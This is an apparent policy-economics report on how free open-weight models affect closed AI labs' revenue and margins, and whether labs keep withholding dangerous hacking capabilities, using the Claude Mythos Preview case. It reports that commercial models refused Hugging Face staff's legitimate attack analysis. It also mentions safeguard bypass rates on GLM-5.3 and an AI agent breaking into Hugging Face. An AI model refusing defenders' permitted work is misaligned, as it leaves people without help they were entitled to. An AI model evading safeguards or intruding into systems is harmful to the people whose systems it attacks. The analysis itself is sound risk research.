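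This report uses Zhang and colleagues' estimates to calculate roughly whether a low price makes up for a weaker model. By May 2026 the best open model was 0.39 standard deviations behind the frontier in capability. At equal prices, the closed model would get about 2.9 times as much use as the open one. Cutting the open model's price to 30% of the closed one's would multiply the open model's use by 2.3 on their lowest estimate of price sensitivity, which is not quite enough to catch up, and by 9.5 on one of their higher estimates, which is more than enough. Zhang and colleagues had no clean experiment in which prices changed for unrelated reasons, so the true figure could lie anywhere in that range.

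The effect of a lead also depends on the type of work. By their estimates, a one-standard-deviation lead multiplies a model's share by about 21 in programming but only 1.7 in trivia. A mediocre free model could therefore take most of the trivia business while barely affecting sales to programmers, who account for half of OpenRouter's classified traffic.

Prices for a given level of capability have fallen sharply. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell to about one sixtieth of its starting level over 45 months, or by 66% a year. Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline of 71% a year when they compared prices while holding capability, speed and other features constant. The decline came from new models that offered more for the money, as developers seldom cut the prices of existing ones.

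DeepSeek priced its V3 and R1 models, released in late 2024 and January 2025, at roughly a tenth of what established competitors charged. Zhang and colleagues found that competitors' list prices barely moved over the following eight weeks, which suggests that the releases did not immediately force other labs to give up margin on their existing products. Those labs may still have lost customers, offered private discounts or charged less for their next models.

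A falling price doesn't necessarily mean a falling margin either. Suppose a job costs $6 to serve and sells for $10, and a year later it costs $2 and sells for $5. The price has halved, but the lab's gross margin (the share of the price left after serving the customer) has risen from 40% to 60%. Better chips and software lower costs for everyone, and closed rivals also undercut each other, so the 71% decline can't be attributed to free models.

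### How long a model keeps its customers

Open models look dominant on OpenRouter when measured by tokens, but not by revenue. Mozilla reported that eight of the ten most used models there in August 2026 were open. Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026 for which Zhang and colleagues could rank developers, with between a third and two thirds of the total.

They mainly asked how quickly a single model loses its earning power. They used 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's pages and its more recent data to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They multiplied each version's tokens by its list price to get its revenue, then tracked its share of all revenue, starting four weeks after launch. A typical frontier version (in the top tenth for capability at launch) lost half of that initial share within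 the next twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had kept about 4% of it.

To work out where the customers went, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least six months old with unchanged prices as a comparison group. They assumed that these were as attractive as ever, so any fall in their combined share meant buyers were choosing something else. They estimated that newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with the same developer. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of it. The four-fifths figure comes from only 28 versions, and it drops to about half if the comparison versions have to be at least a year old.

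The four-fifths loss includes business that Google took from OpenAI, for example, as well as business that DeepSeek took from either, so it doesn't measure the effect of free models alone. A free model also does less damage if it arrives late. Ergo matched a closed model's score 175 days after that model's release, and by that age a typical closed version had already lost about three quarters of its share.

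A version's revenue can also hold steady while its market share falls. OpenRouter's paid sales grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end earned only 8% less than near the start. If OpenRouter's sales had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the drop would have been 67 to 78%. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, and large companies with negotiated contracts probably leave more slowly.

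The leader keeps its place by releasing again. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its own successor's release. Of the 30 frontier versions that entered the market up to May 2026, eight were Anthropic's, and they typically came out a week after a rival's. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of stopping with a simple formula:

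rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the developer's own share of the market and g is how fast the alternatives improve. With θ = 2.74, s = 0.27 and g = 1.03, the rate is about 2.07 a year. A developer that stopped releasing would keep e^−2.07, or roughly 13%, of its share after one year if the rate held steady.

They also estimate how much of this pressure would remain if every closed developer stopped improving and only the open models continued. The rate would be 0.53, which means losing about 41% of market share in a year. But this assumes that open models would keep improving at the same pace with no closed models to learn from. The estimate also relies on a poor measure of open competition, a category made up of free services, unidentified models and very small ones. The category excludes paid use of DeepSeek's main models, and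 its share fell from 27% to 15% after May 2025, even though open models had become much more competitive over the whole period.

### What the labs earn

Anthropic's revenue has kept growing despite the free models, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. However, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. In mid-October, Anthropic had told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). By the end of October, its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion, 19% above its annualized third-quarter revenue.

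An operating loss is a poor guide to gross margin because it also includes the cost of research and staff. The rough estimate below of OpenAI's 2025 gross margin is this report's own, based on Zhang and colleagues' accounts, which rest on company statements and press reports. Their figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion and $8 billion spent on computing to serve users, which leaves a margin of 31%. Excluding the $3.5 billion of that computing used by people who paid nothing raises the margin to 61%. OpenAI therefore reduced its overall margin by giving away a great deal of its own closed product, whatever its rivals did.

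Nobody can observe what these companies would have earned without open models. Some free use replaces a sale, but some would not have happened if people had to pay. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, half of the respondents used both open and closed models, and only 29% used open models alone. Anthropic's rapid growth rules out a collapse in its sales, but not a large loss compared with what it could have charged. Even a small loss would matter because Anthropic's fixed commitments are so large. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its computing commitments by the end of 2030, and at October's rate of sales, each ten percentage points off its gross margin would cost it about $8 billion a year.

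## What does a free substitute do to the payoff of a lab that withholds?

A simple payoff model shows that losing sales to a free AI model often doesn't make a lab more eager to release what it has been holding back. The greater danger comes from the lab's need to pay its bills. The payoff model and all its numbers are original to this report. They illustrate how the pressure works and don't estimate any real lab's position.

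Suppose a lab sells a model of quality q. It has also built a dangerous extra capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, which would raise the quality by d. The lab withholds it. The best free model has quality s. Customers pay only for what they can't get free, so the lab earns m for each unit of its lead over the free model, and nothing once the lead is gone:

Income if the lab withholds = m × max(0, q − s)

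Income if the lab releases = m × max(0, q + d − s)

Here max(0, x) means x, or zero if x is negative. Releasing also does harm, which the lab counts as a loss of h. The lab has to earn at least F to stay in business. For now, h affects what the lab wants to do but doesn't reduce its earnings.

### Why lost sales alone don't tempt a lab

As long as the free model is no better than the product the lab already sells, releasing the extra capability adds m(q + d − s) − m(q − s) = md to the lab's income. The quality of the free model cancels out. When the free model improves, the lab loses the same amount of income whether it releases or withholds, so it has no more to gain from a release than before.

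Once s passes q, the lab earns nothing if it withholds. The gain from releasing is then m(q + d − s), which is less than md and shrinks as the free model improves. When s reaches q + d, the gain is zero because customers can get everything the lab would release for free.

So the gain from releasing never rises as the free model gets better. If h is greater than md, the lab would have withheld the capability if there were no free model, and losing margins to one gives it no new reason to release. A very good free model can even lead a lab to withhold a capability it would otherwise have released. If md is 4 and h is 3, the lab releases while the free model is weak, but withholds once the free model is so good that releasing would bring in only 2. This assumes that h stays fixed, although it probably falls once others offer the same capability.

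### When the lab can't pay its bills

Now let m = 1, q = 10, d = 4, h = 5 and F = 3.

| Quality of the free model | Income if the lab withholds | Income if it releases | Income from releasing, minus harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 | Withholds and survives |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | Prefers to withhold, but survives only by releasing |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | −3 | Can't cover its costs either way |

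In the middle row, the lab still prefers to withhold, since 2 is more than 1. The margin is the same as when the free model was much worse. But withholding earns the lab only 2, which doesn't cover its costs of 3. If it releases, it earns 6 and stays in business.

A lab that withholds can stay in business until s reaches q − F/m, which is 7 here. If it releases, it can stay in business until s reaches q + d − F/m, which is 11. Between 7 and 11, it must release or go out of business. The width of that range is d, so the more capability a lab holds back, the wider the range in which releasing would save it.

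The lab's choice there depends on V, the value it places on staying open beyond this period's income. With a free model of quality 8, withholding is better by 1 before counting V, so the lab releases if V is more than 1. V could be future profits or the good the lab expects to do by remaining at the frontier. In the second case, a lab that cares a lot about safety might release a dangerous capability for what it sees as safety reasons. That argument could be right, but it's very convenient for a company about to run out of money, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the lab was sincere.

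### Customers who want only the best

The result that lost sales don't tempt the lab to release depends on income being proportional to the lead. Suppose every customer uses the best model available and pays the same price for it however small its lead, so that the best model earns 9 and any other earns nothing. With a free model of quality 8, the lab earns 9 whether it releases or not. With a free model of quality 11, it earns nothing by withholding and 9 by releasing. The better free model raises the gain from releasing from 0 to 9, which exceeds the harm of 5, so the lab now wants to release even if it could survive without doing so.

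Income that depends on rank has a similar effect, even if the free model isn't the best on the market. Suppose first place earns 10, second place 6 and third place 1. The lab's quality is 10, a closed rival's is 11 and the free model's is 8, so the lab is second. Releasing would raise its quality to 14 and move it to first place, for a gain of 4, which is less than the harm. If the free model improves to 10.5, the lab drops to third. Releasing would then gain it 9, which is more than the harm, so it releases.

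Real customers are probably somewhere in between. For a rough calculation, we can apply Zhang and colleagues' multipliers for a one-standard-deviation lead, about 21 in programming and 1.7 in trivia, to the ratio of the lab's sales to the free model's use. This assumes that d is worth one standard deviation and that prices don't change.

Releasing takes a lab with 90% of the programming market to 99.5%, a gain of 9.5 percentage points. If a better free model has already cut the lab's share to 50%, releasing takes it to 95.5%, a gain of 45.5 points. In trivia, the gain rises from about 4 points to 13. The free model therefore increases the temptation to release in both markets, but far more in programming, where the leading labs earn much of their money. The gain eventually shrinks if the free model pulls far enough ahead. The gain would also be worth less if the free model lowered the price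 of each sale, as it does in the original economic model.

Anthropic's third quarter gives a little evidence that customers don't all move to the best model straight away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the company's slower growth to "a rough patch in terms of relative practical model quality", while noting claims that demand is usually weak at that time of year. Revenue still rose 47% in the quarter. If every customer had switched immediately, the rough patch would have hurt revenue much more.

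Switching costs help the restrained lab. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, put the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months but argued that customers stay because they have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their own systems. An executive quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) took the opposite view. The executive called the risk of companies moving to cheaper models "existential" and thought some open models were just as good.

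In the model, a switching cost worth 2 units of quality has the same effect as 2 more units of lead. The lab would then earn 4 against a free model of quality 8 and could keep withholding. The switching cost would help only with existing customers, though, since a new company has nothing to switch from.

### Safeguards can go first

A lab may cut safety spending long before it is in danger of closing. Suppose it first pays F for computing and research, then spends whatever is left on safeguards. It has 2 left when the free model's quality is 5, 1 when it is 6, and nothing when it is 7. At 7, the lab is still withholding its dangerous capability and can still pay its other bills, so its restraint looks intact from outside, but it has stopped paying to monitor and test the product it already sells. If adequate safeguards cost 1.5, the lab can no longer fully fund them once the free model's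 quality passes 5.5.

Anthropic doesn't disclose what it spends on safety research. According to *Anthropic招股书曝光* (吕, 2026), a report on a leaked draft of the company's prospectus, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The company acknowledged that safety research competes with other research for computing and staff. Moving that 6% to other research would give it only about 6% more computing. That gain would do little for a lab in serious trouble, so managers are most tempted to cut safety research when they want a small advantage over a close rival.

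Safeguards also reduce sales. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the nine months to September, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33.2 billion. Some of those customers may have broken minor rules or would have stayed if made to comply, but removing all of them would be expensive for a company that made an operating loss over the same period. Each sale also matters more to a lab when a rival's product is cheap.

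Shortly before it went public, Anthropic loosened how its safeguards worked in practice, in response to complaints about cost and about models refusing legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the updated models would trigger 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That figure doesn't measure lost protection, because it doesn't show how much of the change came from better filters and how much from a greater tolerance of risk. If better filters let through only the honest questions, both safety and sales benefit.

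### Harm the lab can't pay for

So far h has stayed fixed while the lab got poorer. But part of h is probably money, in the form of damages and fines, and a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose 3 of the 5 units of harm are damages that a court would order and the other 2 are the lab's own concern for the victims. If a price war leaves the lab able to pay only 1 in damages, its internalised harm falls to 3. That is less than the gain of 4 from releasing, so the lab releases without any change in its values or in the danger. (If it could survive the price war but not the damages, V would pull the other way.)

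Insurance wouldn't necessarily fix this. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even a rich lab would pay for only part of the damage on that scale, so h depends heavily on how much the people running the lab care about the harm.

The prospectus also warns about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers (summarised in Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). Anthropic expects such copying to help rivals sell at lower prices and reproduce its models' capabilities without its safety controls. If releasing d lets others copy enough to raise the free model's quality by 1, the lab gains 3 instead of 4. This risk strengthens the case for withholding, because a lab that keeps a capability entirely to itself gives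 nobody any answers to copy.

### Investors who cover the losses

A lab can survive on less than F if somebody else makes up the difference. When the free model has quality 8, the lab falls 1 short of F each period, so a reserve of 10 would let it withhold for ten periods. But investors may stop funding the lab, or may require a release before providing more.

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it listed its shares in November 2026. It received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, far more than the company's $16.3 billion in revenue or the $3.9 billion in cash generated by its operations.

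Yet Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. That figure is the closest the accounts come to measuring pressure on prices, and it includes pressure from closed rivals as well as from free models.

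Anthropic therefore isn't close to the point where withholding a capability would bankrupt it, but its future bills could bring it closer. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and that many customers have made no long-term commitment. Its computing contracts, however, can require payment for years, even for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease will cost about $125.2 billion over five years, and missing some payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements. So F is large and hard to reduce, while customers can leave quickly.

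Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The share sales bring that to about $264 billion before fees. This report roughly estimates that if Anthropic spent all of that on the $451.6 billion of computing commitments it expects to incur by the end of 2030, it would still need about $187 billion from its operations, or $44 billion a year. That is more than half its run-rate revenue at the end of October, and it would also have to pay its staff and other costs. Investors' money could get Anthropic through a price war of a year or two, but the company would still need a large and profitable business.

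Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to force a release. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. The seven technology companies bought shares that carry no votes. Investors can still refuse to buy new shares or demand a lower price. That threat is weak while the company has plenty of cash but would become serious if sales fell.

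Much less is known about OpenAI, which filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reported that it had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter. These figures offer little reassurance, because OpenAI needs a great many computers and presumably rents most of them. Its rental contracts belong in F just as much as a loan would.

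### Would the spoiler still release?

The analysis so far assumes that a free model is published. Now suppose that a spoiler chooses whether to publish it, and the leader then decides how to respond. Economists solve a game like this backwards, working out first how the leader would respond in each situation and then what the spoiler would choose given that response.

At the start, the best free model has quality 5, so the leader earns 5. The spoiler can publish a better one at a cost of 1, net of any revenue. Every unit the leader gains or loses changes the spoiler's payoff by half a unit in the opposite direction.

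| Quality of the new free model | Leader's position | Leader's response | Leader's income | Spoiler's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Investors cover the shortfall | Withholds | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | No investors, V greater than 1 | Releases | 6 | −1.5 |
| 8 | No investors, V less than 1 | Withholds and closes | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | No investors | Closes | 0 | 1.5 |

If the leader would respond to the free model by releasing d, publishing that model raises the leader's earnings to 6, so a spoiler that expects this response doesn't publish. The spoiler can reduce the earnings of a leader that responds this way only by raising the free model's quality by more than d. The leader's willingness to release the withheld capability deters the spoiler, so the leader can keep withholding it.

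The same logic makes a lab with a firm commitment to restraint an attractive target, because the spoiler knows the lab won't respond with a release of its own. Outside capital lets the leader withhold safely, but it also lets a spoiler that wants to reduce the leader's profits do so without provoking a release. If the spoiler gains only when the leader shuts down, however, patient investors remove its reason to publish.

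Relying on this deterrent would be unwise. It has no effect on a firm that publishes a model for other reasons, such as learning from developers. A leader short of money would then release the dangerous capability, and the public would face both the free model and the capability. A chip maker might not mind the leader's release either, since the new capability needs chips too. A spoiler could also misjudge how the leader would respond.

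Shareholding may be a better restraint on some of the most likely spoilers. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* put Anthropic's value above $1.4 trillion and reported that Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, or roughly 7%. In this report's earlier example, a cloud company gained $1 by destroying $12 of a lab's profit. If it owned 7% of the lab, it would lose about 84 cents through its shares, leaving 16 cents to cover the cost of the release. Amazon still published Ergo less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the size of its stake is one more reason to doubt that Ergo was a spoiler.

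## Does withholding still protect anyone once a substitute is available?

The harm a release adds must eventually fall as the free model improves, but the payoff model in the previous section held it fixed at h. If a free model already lets criminals break into computers, a lab that releases the same skill adds little to what they can do. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a hacking capability would do 5 units of harm if there were no substitutes. If a free model already makes 4 of those units possible, the marginal risk is 1.

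This way of counting can mislead when several labs use it in turn, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If five labs each added 1 unit of harm, each could truthfully call its own contribution small, but total harm would rise by 5 units.

A lab that withholds a capability usually delays others' access to it rather than preventing it permanently. The value of withholding therefore depends on who has to wait and for how long.

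### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software, and they often lack the sophisticated attackers' routes to a model.

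While the lab withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited, so the average wait is one divided by the rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up, so a new free model shortens the wait for everyone who can run it.

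Commey's Proposition 1 gives the time each group can expect to have the capability while the lab withholds it:

discounted years of access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Here λ is the group's rate and ρ is a discount rate, which gives later years less weight. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, having the capability from today is worth 1/0.35, or 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, attackers get 2.09 of those years and defenders get 1.90. Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access if and only if their rate is higher than the defenders'.

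Proposition 2 asks how much capability an immediate release would add for each group by a given date:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still be waiting after t years. If the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), release adds 0.39 for attackers after one year and 0.50 for defenders. Defenders gain more because more of them would still have had nothing. Commey's baseline makes the model somewhat more useful to attackers, which narrows the figures to 0.43 and 0.47. The order can also reverse. If defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and attackers slowly (0.2), release adds 3.7 times as much for the attackers.

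Release may still be the worse choice even when defenders gain more, because these figures leave out opportunistic attackers. They have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly a full unit of it. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm in any attacker's hands as it does good in a defender's. Release then adds 0.50 of good and about 1.39 of harm. If opportunistic attackers did only a tenth as much harm per unit, the total harm would be 0.49, about equal to the good. Any further loss from being unable to recall the weights would then make release the worse choice.

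### When release beats control

Proposition 3 concerns how quickly sophisticated attackers would have to find a substitute before release became the better policy. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose they would do 10 units of discounted harm if they had the model from the start. Suppose release also does 4 units of net good in other ways, after subtracting opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. Withholding can't prevent all 10 units of harm, because attackers find a substitute sooner or later. It prevents

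10 × ρ / (λ + ρ)

which is 2.7 units at Commey's baseline rates. That is less than the 4 units of good that withholding gives up, so release is better. The two policies break even at a rate of 0.525, or an average wait of 1.9 years. If release did only 1 unit of net good, attackers would have to find a substitute within about four months on average before release was better. And if its other effects were harmful overall, withholding would be better however fast the attackers were.

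A lab can also give the model to chosen defenders first and release it publicly later. They get a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Proposition 5 gives the chance of that:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the length of the private period in years. With Commey's μ of 2.5, defenders take just under five months on average to finish. A one-year private period succeeds 70% of the time and a two-week one 9%. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year period succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it barely helps.

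Commey also compared four policies numerically. Under the baseline assumptions, giving defenders the model first did best, slightly ahead of publishing the weights with safeguards. Permanent control came third and publishing with minimal restrictions last. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, defender-first access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are weak evidence about the real world because they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Permanent control did best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrower and 32.3% when they were wider. Nobody has measured the rates used in the comparison, and Commey presents them as illustrations.

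A spoiler release also breaks the model's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When a firm publishes weights, both groups can download them on the same day, though one may be able to use them sooner. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run Kimi K3, and a criminal group with money could rent those more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free software library.

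We cannot rely on companies to choose the policy that is best for the public. Commey points out that a lab earning money from restricted access may restrict too much. A firm that wants to commoditize a competitor's product may release too much, because other people suffer the harm from misuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed this ability in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use the model first.

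It therefore ran Project Glasswing, which was close to Commey's defender-first policy but had no date for public release. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would eventually need the most advanced tools. But it chose its partners for their reach, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

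The partners quickly found serious flaws, more than 10,000 by 22 May according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. On the same date, the public dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reports and 97 known patches for flaws of every severity. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. These are early figures, and they probably leave out some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7,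 a weaker model that was already on sale. A longer head start would therefore have helped open-source software little without more people to write and check the patches.

Another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught up with Mythos Preview almost at once. Both were tested in April, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counted them among the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. An open model took longer. On 14 August the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes those two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. At Commey's baseline rates, a private period of that length has a 9% chance of success.

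In late September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous, but others put GLM-5.3 at about the same level. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Commey argues that safeguards anyone can remove could still deter casual attackers, but GLM-5.3's probably wouldn't deter many.

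The public had no free equivalent of Mythos Preview for a little under five months. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. The first one with open weights appeared less than three months later.

### Did the perimeter fail within weeks?

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that Anthropic controlled access to one model but not to the capability. R Street, a think tank that supports open-source AI, cites the security firms Vidoc and Aisle, which searched the same code that Mythos Preview had searched and got comparable results by running several older open models in parallel. It also cites the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which reported that its system for coordinating models matched Mythos. In June, Uren (2026) took a similar view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

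R Street is right that the ability to find flaws was already widespread. Anthropic said in May that many generally available models could find large numbers of them. But someone searching the same code after Anthropic's announcement knows there is something to find. Finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack, and Mythos Preview had a greater advantage in turning flaws into working exploits. Coordinating several models also takes skill, so this route helped sophisticated attackers more than opportunistic ones.

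Direct tests that summer don't support the claim that open models had caught up. In July CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and got about as far in a simulated attack on a company network as one released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

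Kimi K3, the strongest open model on general tests that July, was further from Mythos than its ranking suggests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) set it 41 tasks exploiting known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level of success, running any code the attacker liked, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could already threaten a small, badly defended network.

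In October Epoch AI estimated a longer lag, even after GLM-5.3 had come out. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability and scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count those months back from late October, roughly to the announcement of Mythos Preview. That would explain why the estimate is longer than the four months between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

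R Street's argument is stronger on how restrictions hinder defenders. In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models. Commey recounts that the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The refusals came from safeguards on models already on sale, not from a decision to withhold one, but they still delayed the defenders.

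It is harder to say whether the delay prevented much harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, since little seemed to change in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert still largely held to the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

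We can infer little from a quiet September about what would have happened if attackers had had a similar model in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had fixed some of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, because defenders, like attackers, use AI to look for flaws.

### How long a delay is worth having

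If the lab never schedules a public release, Commey's formula for a head start gives the chance that defenders finish first as the attackers' average wait divided by the sum of that wait and the defenders' average deployment time. The table, calculated for this report, applies this simplified formula to a few cases.

| Attackers' average wait | Defenders take 2 weeks | Defenders take 3 months | Defenders take a year |
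|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| 6.5 months | 93% | 68% | 35% |
| 12 months | 96% | 80% | 50% |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's lag as a rough estimate of the attackers' wait. Commey warns that the two differ, since a state may have already stolen a model and a petty criminal may not know how to use a free one. Still, the table suggests that defenders can gain more by working faster than from a longer delay. With a wait of 6.5 months, cutting deployment from a year to three months raises the chance from 35% to 68%, while nearly doubling the wait raises it only to 50%.

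Anthropic found that serious flaws discovered by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and users still have to install the patch. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so defenders can lose their head start if users update slowly.

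How long attackers wait for a free version also depends on whether the lab releases the capability. Others can train copies on a released model's answers, so a lab that releases a capability because it expects a free version in six months may make that version arrive sooner.

Once a free model has a dangerous capability, withholding the same capability protects very little. Anthropic can still do some good by holding back a stronger model. It still limits *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations, but this protects only against what Mythos 5.2 can do and the best free model can't.

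A free model that is good at ordinary work but poor at hacking leaves the marginal risk almost unchanged. Kimi K3, for example, ranked just behind two closed models on a widely used general index, so it could compete for a lab's programming customers, but it was a poor substitute for Mythos Preview. In the previous section's model, such a release raises s and leaves h unchanged. The lab has less money to pay for restraint, but the public needs that restraint as much as before.

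The lab can limit the damage by selling the ordinary capabilities and withholding only the dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. It scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. If the difference is that small for most customers, withholding the dangerous capabilities loses Anthropic few sales, and a free model like Kimi K3 hurts it mainly by competing with Fable.

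## Do free models make labs race faster or slower?

A lab that loses customers to a free model might hurry to build a better one, or it might decide that the next model is no longer worth the cost. The choice matters for restraint because a lab that pauses loses less when its rivals are moving slowly. Free models change how much labs can invest, what a lead is worth and how many labs are in the race. Some of these effects speed up the race and others slow it down.

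### Less money for the next model

In the payoff model above, a better free model doesn't change how much a lab gains from a fixed improvement to its product, as long as the free model is worse than what the lab already sells. The same is true of training a new model. But a lab needs months to earn back the cost of training, and free models keep improving in the meantime.

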